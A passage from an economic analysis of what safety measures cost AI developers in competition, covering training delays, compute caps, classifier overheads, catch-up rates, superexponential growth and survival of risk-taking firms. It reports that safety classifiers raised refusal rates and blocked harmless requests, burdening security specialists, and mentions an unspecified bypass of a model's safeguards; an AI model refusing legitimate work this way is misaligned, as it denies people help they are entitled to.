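Lifland estimates a still smaller effect for the six-week pretraining delay, which postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates this. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and the eventual training run can use whatever its researchers learn in the meantime. That probably explains why so little of the six weeks is lost.

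The commercial loss could be larger. Customers can't use a model that is still waiting for training, even if the research behind it has improved. In the market that doubles every nine months, a firm that lost three days of growth would be 0.8% smaller, while one that lost all six weeks would be 10% smaller. Anthropic's loss is probably between the two, depending on how many customers the new model would have attracted. It could also be close to zero if Anthropic had just finished pretraining one model and would have spent those weeks refining it anyway, a possibility raised by a commenter on StanislavKrym's post. Reece notes that OpenAI had paused training earlier in the year, so at least one close rival had a similar setback.

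### Cutting research compute

In a modified version of the AI Futures Project's model, a tenfold cut in research compute slows a developer's progress about sixfold, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The cut applies equally to experiments, the AI systems that do research, and the training of new models. An otherwise equal rival that made no cut would progress as far in one month as this developer does in about six months.

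In the model, a developer's capability is the sum of all its training computation, with each unit weighted by how efficient the software was at the time. Right after the cut, each month adds a tenth as much to the total as before, so progress is a tenth as fast. But the software keeps improving while the total hardly grows, so each month's training adds a growing percentage to the total. Progress therefore speeds up again until it matches the software's rate of improvement.

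That rate has fallen too, because the developer runs fewer experiments, but it has fallen less than tenfold. Researchers can drop their least promising experiments first. Against this, a developer with less compute needs better software to reach the same capability, and each further improvement is harder to find. In a simplified form of the model, the slowdown N is

N = (f · 10^β)^(1 / (1 + β))

where f is the factor by which the cut reduces research effort, and β (beta) measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If research effort falls fourfold and β is 1, progress slows 6.3-fold. With β at zero it would slow fourfold, and with a very large β almost tenfold. The true slowdown is probably somewhat greater than the model's estimate, because the model lets a developer build on its earlier training forever, whereas real developers sometimes have to start a new model from scratch.

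Some proposals would impose such cuts by law. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that capping capability research at 15% of each company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. In the paper's example company, capability research takes 64% of compute before any cap, so the cap would cut it to about a quarter of its former level. The company could use the freed compute to serve customers, which would raise its sales now but slow the improvement of its future models. A cap on all American developers would open no gap between them, but a developer that adopted it alone would fall behind the rest.

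A cap and a waiting period also slow progress at different times. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, expect a cap to slow progress at once and a waiting period to matter more in the longer term. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Compared with limits on research compute, the rule would allow faster progress at first and slower progress once AI was more capable. This is because the faster progress is, the worse a nine-month-old model is compared with a new one.

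A developer that reserves a fixed fraction of its compute for safety can fall behind by a fixed amount of time without growing more slowly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of task that AI can complete as growing at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving the second rate halves the first. Setting aside a constant fifth of compute leaves both rates unchanged. If compute doubles every nine months, 80% of today's supply equals the whole supply of three months ago, so the developer ends up about three months behind and stays there. This requires investors who keep expanding the supply regardless. If the developer pays for its chips out of sales, the tax on reinvested output is the better guide. The paper's model also rules out an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone, in which a three-month lag could matter far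 more.

Even a lasting lag in research may matter less to an actor that has more compute than its rivals. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that slowing down may have little or no effect on the United States' overall speed, because its main advantage over China is that it has about nine times as much AI compute.

### Measured costs of safeguards

Developers can directly measure some drawbacks of safety measures in products they already sell. Some of the best documented are those of Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers*, AI programs that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block exchanges that could help someone do serious harm. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version added 23.7% to the compute needed to answer users. The researchers estimated this from the cost of processing a random sample of real queries,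 assuming an efficient setup. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal per 260 conversations.

A year or so of engineering reduced these overheads considerably. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a newer system that screens all traffic with a classifier that needs little compute and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. The system uses a fortieth of the compute of a simpler design that checks every exchange in full, and it refuses 0.05% of real traffic. (The fortyfold saving is relative to that simpler design, not the first version, so it doesn't mean that the 23.7% overhead has fallen to 0.6%.) According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the new system is also harder to defeat.

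Even the first version's overhead was a modest part of a developer's total costs, because it applied only to answering users. In Larsen and Dean's example, the company uses 4% of its compute for classifiers and 19% for serving customers. If the 4% were a tax on output in the reinvestment formula, the growth gap would be 0.008 a year, which would lower a 50% share to 48% in ten years.

However, safeguards can hinder some customers more than averages show. A security specialist who looks for weaknesses in software asks many of the same questions as a criminal, and so is much more likely to be refused than someone planning a holiday. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) acknowledges that many users found the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5 too broad. The company had made them especially strict for cybersecurity. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is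 Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* (Montti, 2026) reports that the model returned after the suspension with a new classifier that could also block harmless requests. This fits Cotton-Barratt's picture of an ongoing problem in which engineers reduce the burden of one safeguard, and then a more capable model needs another.

Weak safeguards can also be expensive, as the suspension shows. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and a related model, and the company had to disable both for everyone. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company considered the weakness minor but still lost sales while the models were disabled.

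### When safety work pays for itself

Some safety work makes a product better, which makes the tax negative. In 2022 OpenAI trained a model called InstructGPT to follow instructions by using human ratings, a method that researchers had developed partly for alignment. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The training lowered scores on some standard tests, but OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing in some ordinary pretraining.

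Safety practices can also help a company hire. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that such practices sometimes attract customers too. He sees this as part of a "race to the top", in which rivals copy good practices to compete for staff and customers. If he is right, the research labour Anthropic gains offsets part of what it spends on safety, though he gives no figures for how much.

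Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement of its delay. This is weak evidence that investors did not see the delay as bad news, since it covers only one morning's trading, and rumours that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption could also have moved the price. But a higher share price does make it cheaper for a company to raise money, and a company that can raise money cheaply doesn't have to slow its growth to pay for safety.

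## When a lead widens by itself and when rivals catch up

A firm that falls behind can copy its rival. The further ahead the rival is, the more there is to copy, so the simplest model removes a fixed fraction of the gap each year. If x is the logarithm of the rival's size divided by the cautious firm's, then

dx/dt = s − λ · x

where s is the handicap, the amount that caution adds to the gap each year, and λ (lambda) is the *catch-up rate*, the fraction of the gap closed each year by imitation, leaks, trade and purchase. The gap widens until copying removes as much as the handicap adds. It then equals s/λ, and the two firms grow at the same rate.

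With a λ of 0.14, a gap halves in five years if nothing adds to it. With a handicap of 0.05, the gap settles at 0.36, which leaves the cautious firm about 30% smaller than its rival. If the two began as equals, the cautious firm's market share settles at 41%. Without copying, its share would reach 41% in about seven years and keep falling.

The table gives the cautious actor's final size as a percentage of its rival's, for two actors that start equal.

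| Time for copying to halve a gap | Handicap of 0.02 | Handicap of 0.05 | Handicap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 99% | 96% | 87% |
| 2 years | 94% | 87% | 56% |
| 5 years | 87% | 70% | 24% |
| 20 years | 56% | 24% | 0.3% |

The cautious actor ends at less than half its rival's size only if its handicap, s, is more than 0.69 times the decay rate, λ. With a five-year half-life, the handicap would have to exceed 0.10 a year. It would have to be about 0.31 a year to shrink the cautious actor from half the market to a tenth.

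Firms can copy a rival's software and methods much more easily than they can win its customers, though. Suppose the 0.36 is a gap in the quality of the two services, and each log point of quality adds 0.1 log points to annual growth. The quality gap stops widening, but the cautious firm still grows 0.036 log points a year more slowly, so its share keeps falling. Its share settles only if the market works like the logit model, in which a fixed difference in quality gives a fixed difference in share.

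### How fast rivals catch up in AI

Most measurements of catch-up in AI compare either open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, or Chinese developers with American ones. These comparisons show how closely a developer with fewer resources can follow a leader, but they don't separate cautious developers from less-constrained ones.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability. By this index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. For open-weight models, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months for the first part of 2026.

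A four-month lag means the best open model scores what the best closed model scored four months ago. The open model may take longer than four months to reach today's frontier. The gap in 2026 was 8 points on the index, and according to Epoch AI the frontier has been advancing by 14 points a year. At that pace, the open model would need nearly seven months to gain 8 points.

Open models tend to lag further behind on harder or less familiar tests. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs, and six to seven months in cybersecurity.

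In cybersecurity the lag seems to have shortened. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated networks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open models perform like closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. They are also cheap. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5, on tasks that both always solved. But AISI warns that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2, another open model AISI tested, was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

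The lag also changes abruptly with individual releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different index, reports that the lag peaked near ten months around December 2024 and shrank to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. In May 2026, Amodei said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Of the 35 tests that Moonshot chose and published, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and the newer Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). These tests covered general ability, so they don't show that Amodei was wrong about cyber capabilities.

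### From a lag to a catch-up rate

A short lag can have two causes. The follower may copy quickly, or it may be nearly as fast as the leader on its own. If r is the speed at which the follower would progress alone, as a fraction of the leader's, and T is the lag in years, then in the steady state

λ = (1 − r) / T

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. In the AI Futures Project's model, a tenfold cut in research compute slows progress about sixfold. If Chinese developers would progress at a sixth of the leader's speed without copying, a lag of four to seven months implies a catch-up rate of 1.4 to 2.5 a year, at which copying would halve any gap in three to six months.

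If rivals could reach 90% of the leader's speed on their own, the same lags imply a rate of only 0.17 to 0.30 and a half-life of two to four years. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives some support to this second view. According to the article, the simplest explanation for the success of Zhipu (now Z.ai) is that the company is very good at its work and has developed the same line of models for longer than almost anyone.

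There is also evidence of copying through *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Fast Company Middle East reports that one actor allegedly sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to extract the patterns of its reasoning. Distillation raises λ, while American export controls on AI chips lower r by limiting how fast Chinese developers can progress by themselves. If λ stays the same, cutting r from a half to a sixth lengthens the lag by two-thirds. A follower that copies fast enough therefore stays close even when controls badly slow its own research. Epoch AI's comparison of lags can't show how well the controls work, because it starts in 2023, after the controls began in October 2022.

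The cause of the lag matters a lot for a cautious developer. If safety work slows its progress by 10%, it ends up 18 days behind an otherwise equal rival at a catch-up rate of 2, and four months behind at a rate of 0.3. Both figures assume that the cautious developer copies from its rival as freely as Chinese developers copy from American ones. A company that refuses to break its rivals' terms of service may have a lower catch-up rate.

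### Growth that speeds up with size

When growth speeds up, a follower that stays the same length of time behind falls further behind in size, as with the six-week delay. Similarly, income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is now about a twenty-fifth, even though industrial technology eventually reached Mali.

Some researchers expect AI to make growth *superexponential*, meaning that the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, explains why. Today a richer country can buy more machines but can't quickly produce more workers. With artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI and robots that can do people's mental and physical work, it could use its output to add labour, which would produce more output and so allow it to add still more labour. Davidson acknowledges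 that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

His example of such growth is the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k · Y₀ · t)

where Y is output, Y₀ is its starting value and k sets the speed. The growth rate at any time is k · Y, so an economy ten times as large grows ten times as fast. Take two economies that start at 1 and 0.9, with k equal to 1. If one unit of time is 30 years, the larger begins with growth of about 3.3% a year.

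| Time | Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 10 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 29.7 | 100 | 8.3 | 12 |

For most of the first 27 years, the two economies look like close competitors. Then the ratio rises from 2 to 12 in less than three years. The equation eventually gives infinite output, so it can only describe a period before growth reaches physical limits.

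The size of the larger economy's lead depends on how long growth keeps accelerating. In this example, the ratio of the larger economy's output to the smaller one's is 1 plus 0.11 times the larger economy's output, measured as a multiple of its starting level. If growth stopped accelerating after the larger economy's output had risen tenfold, it would stay about twice as large as the smaller one. It would have to grow almost 900-fold to produce 99% of their combined output.

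Under superexponential growth, a one-time loss that reduces the level of output also reduces the economy's growth rate from then on, so the damage keeps growing.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

On its own, the equation implies that the country that starts largest eventually produces nearly everything. Davidson considers four objections, beginning with trade. Countries that trade freely grow as one economy, so the largest trading bloc outgrows the others, even if the largest country is outside it. The United States produces about 25% of world output, and the countries that produce the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks AI could raise the United States above that threshold. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he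 estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

No country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries, and cutting off trade would force each side to make what it used to import. Davidson imagines that a sudden break cuts everyone's output to a third. The larger bloc would remain larger, and if its economy doubled every year or faster, it would recover soon. It could also separate gradually, or use the threat of separation to get better terms.

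He finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. A leader has to discover new technologies, while rivals can copy them by taking apart its products, training their models on its AI's answers, or learning from what its companies publish. Even the leader's own companies would spread the technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn a great deal by telling German workers, for example, how to build robots in German factories. The robots and the next generation of factories would then be in Germany.

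The fourth objection is that shutting out rivals sets a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can shut out the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later shut out the remaining 25. People who foresee this may refuse to join the original 51. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop its own citizens from splitting off.

He concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

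The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, thinks Davidson overestimates diffusion. He argues that people take months to obtain, understand and copy a new product. If AI speeds up the leader's progress a hundredfold, a six-month lead equals fifty years of ordinary progress, and the copy is obsolete before anyone finishes it. Leaks should also become rarer once AI systems do the research, because fewer people will know anything worth leaking. Davidson replied that the followers would have advanced AI too, and that it should speed up copying with clues at least as much as discovery without them.

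Much of their disagreement is about whether followers can get AI nearly as good as the leader's. Several competing AI companies would probably sell to German manufacturers, while a monopoly might refuse or sell them a weaker model. It also matters how long the software explosion lasts compared with the build-up of robots and factories. If better software stops giving large gains before most of the factories are built, followers may have years to catch up.

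A company would find it harder than a country to outgrow the rest of the world, but Davidson considers it surprisingly plausible. In his scenario, the company has a monopoly on frontier AI for a limited time and must own more physical capital than everyone else before the monopoly ends. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. If the company acquires $1 trillion and then has nine months, its capital must double every month, which gives $512 trillion. Davidson expected capital to double about once a year just after AGI, which would leave the company with only $1.7 trillion. He later decided to count the time from the end of the software explosion, when AI would be better at designing machines that copy themselves. This made the scenario more plausible to him, though he still thought it unlikely.

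A country that outgrew the rest might still not be able to control them. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States can't dictate to Russia because Russia has nuclear weapons. A cautious country that lost most of its share of world output could keep its independence if it could still deter an attack, but it would probably lose much of its influence over how others use AI.

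### Technology, deployment and hardware

Davidson's equation has no term for diffusion, while the catch-up formula has no way for a lead to feed itself. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, written for the research organisation RAND, combines the two. He models a leading and a following bloc, both with AGI that can replace any human worker, and tracks three gaps between them: in the quality of their technology (x), in how widely they deploy it (z) and in their hardware (h). All are logarithms. The leader begins with a head start that lasts between three months and two years and then fades. After that, the gaps follow

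dx/dt = β · min(z, h) − a · x

dz/dt = ρ · x − b · z − τ · max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = μ · y − c · h

where a, b and c are the catch-up rates for technology, deployment and hardware. (Sytsma writes them with the opposite sign.) The other terms let one lead feed another:

- β (beta) is learning by doing. The bloc that uses more AI learns more from using it and improves its technology faster.
- ρ (rho) measures how much better technology leads to wider deployment.
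- μ (mu) is reinvestment. The gap in income, y, pays for a wider gap in hardware.
- τ (tau) holds deployment back when there is too little hardware to run it.

Suppose that hardware is plentiful. If the leader's technology is ahead by x, its lead in deployment settles at ρx/b. Learning from that deployment adds βρx/b to the technology gap each year, while imitation removes ax. The gap therefore widens by itself if

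β · ρ > a · b

A lead can still widen when either loop is weak, as long as catch-up is even slower. A technology lead can also grow without help from deployment if *a* is negative, which means that better AI speeds up AI research by more than rivals can copy. Sytsma calls this case an intelligence explosion.

A shortage of hardware weakens the link between technology and deployment, but it also creates another feedback loop. The leader earns more and can buy more hardware, so it deploys more and therefore learns more. When capital adjusts quickly, the lead widens by itself if βμ is greater than a(c − μ).

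Sytsma illustrates the model with four sets of numbers.

| Scenario | a and b | β and ρ | β·ρ | a·b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.05, 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0625 | Follower catches up |
| Intelligence explosion | −0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.01 | Lead widens |
| Development flywheel | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.04 | Lead widens |
| Stable gap | 0.15, 0.15 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.0225 | Gap persists |

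Only the shortage of hardware keeps the lead from widening in the last row, where 0.08 is well above 0.0225. Here βμ is 0.01 and a(c − μ) is 0.015, so the gap shrinks, but by my reading of the equations it would take about 32 years to halve.

Adding a handicap s to the model's first equation introduces a cautious actor, which the original model lacks. When hardware is plentiful and the lead doesn't widen by itself, the technology gap settles at s / (a − βρ/b). The feedback loops in effect lower the catch-up rate. With a and b at 0.15 and no feedback, a handicap of 0.05 leaves the cautious bloc's technology at 72% of its rival's level. If β and ρ are both 0.1, that level falls to 55%. Once βρ exceeds ab, the gap never settles, however small the handicap.

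### How much the simulations show

Nobody has measured β or ρ for AGI, so Sytsma runs the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The follower catches up in only 20–24% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how fast capital adjusts. In 39–62% of runs, the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires an average growth gap of 0.23 a year. In the remaining runs, the lead is self-reinforcing, but the leader is on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

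These percentages mostly reflect the ranges from which Sytsma draws his parameters. He draws a from −0.50 to 0.30, so 62.5% of draws have an intelligence explosion before the simulation starts. He draws β and ρ from 0 to 1, and b from 0.09 to 0.36. Among the draws without an intelligence explosion, βρ exceeds ab about 86% of the time. Across all draws, about 95% meet the condition for a widening lead when hardware is plentiful, and about 80% meet the corresponding condition when it is scarce. The 80% nearly matches the share of runs in which the lead widens.

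Other ranges would give very different results. If β and ρ ran from 0 to 0.1, only about 4% of the draws without an intelligence explosion would meet the condition for plentiful hardware. The range for a stops at 0.30, so copying takes at least 2.3 years to halve a technology gap, while the lags between AI developers may imply a half-life of a few months. If a were 2 and β and ρ kept their original ranges, about 22% of draws would meet the condition. Today's lags may be a poor guide to a world with AGI, particularly if Kokotajlo is right about copying. But the simulations can't show whether leads will widen, and Sytsma says they are not forecasts.

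The runs are more useful for comparing causes. Of the roughly 2,000 that reach a hundredfold gap, 96% have an intelligence explosion. Nearly all the others depend on reinvestment in hardware, and only two depend on the loop between technology and deployment alone. Runs with an intelligence explosion take about ten years on average to reach that gap, and the others usually take longer.

Sytsma also tests what a follower can do once the leader is five times as rich. One policy, *full-stack denial*, restricts the leader's chips, supply chains and learning. At medium strength, it prevents a hundredfold gap in 67.5% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6.2% of cases with one. A milder policy, which keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, prevents the gap in 14.5% and 0.6% of cases, respectively. The first comparison includes only about 80 runs without an explosion.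 The poor results with an explosion are partly built into the model, since the medium policy raises *a* by 0.04 when *a* can be as low as −0.50. Strong denial prevents the gap in about a quarter of the cases with an explosion if it starts early enough.

### When the cautious actor leads

The RAND model assumes that AGI reliably does what its operators want, so it leaves out accidents, which are the main reason to be cautious. Adding a handicap for cautious actors to the model therefore shows the disadvantages of caution but not the benefits.

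A cautious leader may be able to slow down without losing much of its lead if its followers mostly copy. Suppose a follower is four months behind and, without copying, would progress at a sixth of the leader's current speed. If the leader slows by 10%, the follower has less to copy and slows too, so the lead shrinks by only about three days. But if the follower could manage 90% of that speed without copying, the same slowdown would eventually erase the lead. The leader therefore needs to know how much of its rivals' progress comes from copying, which it can't tell from how far behind they are.

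Some safety measures also make copying harder. Better protection of a model's weights keeps them from both criminals and competitors, so part of what Anthropic spends on security may lengthen its lead. Monitoring for mass prompting also makes distillation harder. Refusing to sell a model would protect it further, but the developer would lose the revenue that pays for its next one.

If growth is superexponential, the leader can be more cautious than its rival and stay ahead, but only up to a limit. In Davidson's equation, an economy of size 1 stays ahead of one of size 0.9 as long as caution lowers its k by less than 10%. If the reduction is 9%, it eventually pulls far ahead, but if the reduction is 11%, the rival eventually overtakes it and pulls far ahead. The length of a single pause is also limited. In the example with a 30-year unit of time, the smaller economy is 3.3 years behind the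 larger one on the same growth path, so the larger one would lose its lead if it paused for longer than that.

### When the cautious actor trails

A cautious follower's prospects depend on its access to the leader's technology. It can bear a large safety tax while it can buy the leader's models, hire from the same pool of engineers and read the same research. If the leader stops selling and publishing, λ falls and the same tax puts the follower much further behind. A cautious company or country that relies on copying should therefore worry about losing access even when its current lag is short.

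A cautious firm may not need the most capable models for most of its business. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models are fast and capable enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. A cautious firm that processes invoices could use last year's model, spend some of the savings on reviewers and still read invoices as accurately as its rival. But a firm that tries to find software vulnerabilities before attackers do can't rely on a model that is a year behind.

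A self-reinforcing lead is much more dangerous for a follower than one that rivals can close, because the follower's safety measures slow it down and widen a gap that is already growing. The follower's best chance is to buy more hardware or join a larger trading bloc while the gap is small. It could also postpone the most expensive safety measures until it has caught up, if the risks allow.

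## What accidents and bankruptcies do to the bolder actor's advantage

The less-constrained invoice firm saves money by paying without review, but one day a fraudster may empty its accounts. We can model such risks by giving each less-constrained (or bold) firm a *hazard* h, the continuous yearly rate at which accidents, scandals or insolvency destroy such firms. The chance of lasting t years is e^(−h·t), so a firm with a hazard of 0.1 has a 9.5% chance of failing within a year.

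Let bold firms grow faster than cautious ones by s log points a year for as long as they survive. If there are many of them and they fail independently, failures remove a fraction h of the group's total size each year. The growth gap between the two groups is then

d = s − h

and the bold group gains share only if s exceeds h.

Suppose a hundred bold firms and a hundred cautious ones start at the same size, and the bold firms have a growth advantage s of 0.2 a year and a failure rate h of 0.1 a year. After ten years, about 37 bold firms are left, but each is 7.4 times as large as a cautious firm. Together they have 73% of the market, even though most of the bold firms have failed.

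Two details can move the break-even point. First, cautious firms also fail, sometimes because they run out of money while paying for safety, so only the difference between the two groups' failure rates matters. Second, bankruptcy rarely destroys everything. If other bold firms take over half of a failed firm's business, such as its software and clients, the bold group loses 0.05 a year instead of 0.1.

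### One or two bold rivals

A frontier developer has only a handful of rivals, so it can't rely on averages. Against one bold rival of equal size, with the same s and h, a cautious firm has a 63% chance of being alone in the market after ten years and a 37% chance of holding 12% of it. Against two such rivals, there is a 40% chance that both fail, a 46% chance that one survives and a 14% chance that both survive, leaving the cautious firm with 6% of the market.

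The cautious firm also has to last until its rival fails. If its investors give up once the rival is three times as large, they will wait five and a half years, and there is a 58% chance that the rival will still be in business. In general, the chance that a rival of equal size grows to R times the cautious firm's size before it fails is

R^(−h/s)

If investors hold on until the rival is ten times as large, that chance falls to 32%. Only the ratio of h to s matters here, so if AI doubled both the bold firm's hazard and its advantage, the odds would stay the same but everything would happen in half the time.

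### Why long-run growth follows the geometric mean

A single bold firm facing a constant hazard h is certain to fail eventually. Yet if its growth rate exceeds h, its average size across all possible outcomes grows forever. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes the same puzzle for a gambler who can repeatedly bet any part of his capital at even money and wins more often than he loses.

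Suppose a gambler wins 60% of his even-money bets. If he bets everything each time, his expected capital grows by 20% a bet, faster than under any other plan. But the first loss ruins him. After ten bets, he has a 0.6% chance of owning 1,024 times his original capital and a 99.4% chance of having nothing.

Betting half is also too much. A win multiplies the gambler's capital by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5, so the average gain is 10% a bet. After six wins and four losses, however, $100 has become $71. Because gains and losses multiply, long-run growth depends on the geometric mean of the multipliers, here 1.5^0.6 · 0.5^0.4, or 0.967, so he typically loses 3.3% a bet.

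*Kelly's rule* is to bet the fraction of capital that makes the average logarithm of capital grow fastest. For an even-money bet, this fraction is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which is 20% in this case.

| Fraction bet each time | Average gain per bet | $100 after six wins and four losses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | $116 |
| 20% | 4% | $122 |
| 40% | 8% | $98 |
| 50% | 10% | $71 |
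| 100% | 20% | $0 |

Kelly showed that in an endless game, a gambler who follows the rule will almost certainly get ahead of anyone who bets a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead. The result depends on reinvestment. Kelly wrote that a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week, but not his winnings, should go for the highest average return. Owners who take their profits out of a bold firm every year are in a similar position, since a later collapse doesn't affect the money they have already taken out. *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* points out that the rule is the best policy only for investors with one particular attitude to risk. But the rule does predict who ends up with the most money, which is what matters for market share.

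A large group of bold firms that fail independently resembles a gambler who spreads his capital over many small bets at once, because the losses average out each year. They don't average out if one event can ruin most of the group, for example because all the firms rent the same flawed AI model. McNamara, Dall and Houston (2025), in *Scales of risk and adaptive ‘dread’*, calculate the difference for animals that carry the same gene. If each catastrophe kills a fraction p of the carriers, it slows their long-run growth by more than the average death rate would suggest. The average rate has to be multiplied by

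α = −ln(1 − p) / p

which is 1.5 if a catastrophe kills 60% of the carriers and 2.6 if it kills 90%. Applied to bold firms that lose an average of 0.1 a year, this raises the effective loss to 0.15 or 0.26. With an advantage of 0.2, they still gain share in the 60% case but lose it in the 90% case. A record of fast growth and few failures is therefore less reassuring if the firms could all fail together.

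### Do overconfident investors survive?

Economists have argued about a financial version of this problem since the 1950s, when Milton Friedman reasoned that investors with mistaken beliefs lose money to better-informed ones and so disappear. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) gives a counterexample. Some traders in its model underestimate how much returns vary, so they buy more of the risky asset and can earn more on average. The probability that they eventually own a large share of all wealth is close to one, even though they take excessive risks and spend more.

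Kelly's rule helps explain why a little overconfidence can speed growth while too much leads to ruin. In the gambling example, a rational but nervous investor might bet 10% of his capital each time. An overconfident investor who bets 18% grows his capital faster because he is closer to the best fraction for growth, but one who bets 50% is ruined.

The model assumes that the overconfident traders don't affect prices. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, object that under this assumption the two kinds of trader aren't really trading with each other. If overconfident traders came to own most of the market, prices would reflect their mistakes, and rational traders might profit from them.

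The same two economists had proved a result closer to Friedman's view in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006). It applies to *complete* markets, where people can buy or sell a claim on every possible event. There, if everyone is equally patient, the investors with the most accurate beliefs end up with the wealth, and attitudes to risk make no difference. In *The Market Organism* (2006), they give each investor a survival index,

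ln β − I

where β measures patience and I measures how wrong the investor's beliefs are. An investor whose index is lower than someone else's eventually disappears. In their worked example, β is also the fraction of wealth that an investor saves each period, and the difference between two investors' indices is the average growth gap between them.

If a disaster has a true yearly chance of 10%, an investor who puts it at 2% has an I of 0.084, enough to cut his share of all wealth from half to a tenth in about 26 years. If he puts it at 20%, I is smaller, at 0.037 a year. Saving more can make up for the error: an investor who believes the chance is 2% and saves 98% of his wealth each year keeps up with one who estimates the chance exactly right and saves 90%.

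Blume and Easley's result can fail when markets are incomplete. Optimists may push up the price of an asset so far that rational investors choose to save less, and the rational investors' share of wealth then shrinks toward zero. This exception matters for AI because nobody can buy or sell a claim on most AI accidents.

Other economists have found exceptions even in complete markets. In *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2003) model rational and irrational traders who all affect prices and consume only at the end. If the rational traders are exactly as careful as Kelly's rule prescribes, they end up with nearly all the wealth. If they are more careful, moderate optimists end up with it instead, while pessimists and extreme optimists lose out. In a market with 18% yearly volatility and a risk aversion of 3, where 1 corresponds to Kelly's rule,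 traders can overestimate the economy's yearly growth by up to 13 percentage points and still end up with nearly all the wealth.

Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, models investors' dislike of risk separately from their willingness to postpone spending. He finds that less accurate investors can dominate, or coexist with more accurate ones, under a broad range of plausible assumptions. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) reports that even where mistaken investors must eventually lose, the process is extremely slow, and slight differences in preferences can reverse it. Overconfident investors can therefore win, usually because rational investors take less risk than Kelly's rule prescribes or save less, but too much overconfidence is still ruinous.

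The theory also gives a reason to distrust short records. *Three Essays in Macroeconomics and Finance* (Li, 2022) models an economy with rare disasters in which some investors are deliberately pessimistic. Their share of wealth declines slowly in normal times and jumps when a disaster comes. A cautious AI firm could lose market share for ten years only because no disaster has happened yet. If disasters strike bold firms once every 20 years on average, the chance of seeing none in ten years is 61%.

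### When the disaster also strikes the cautious

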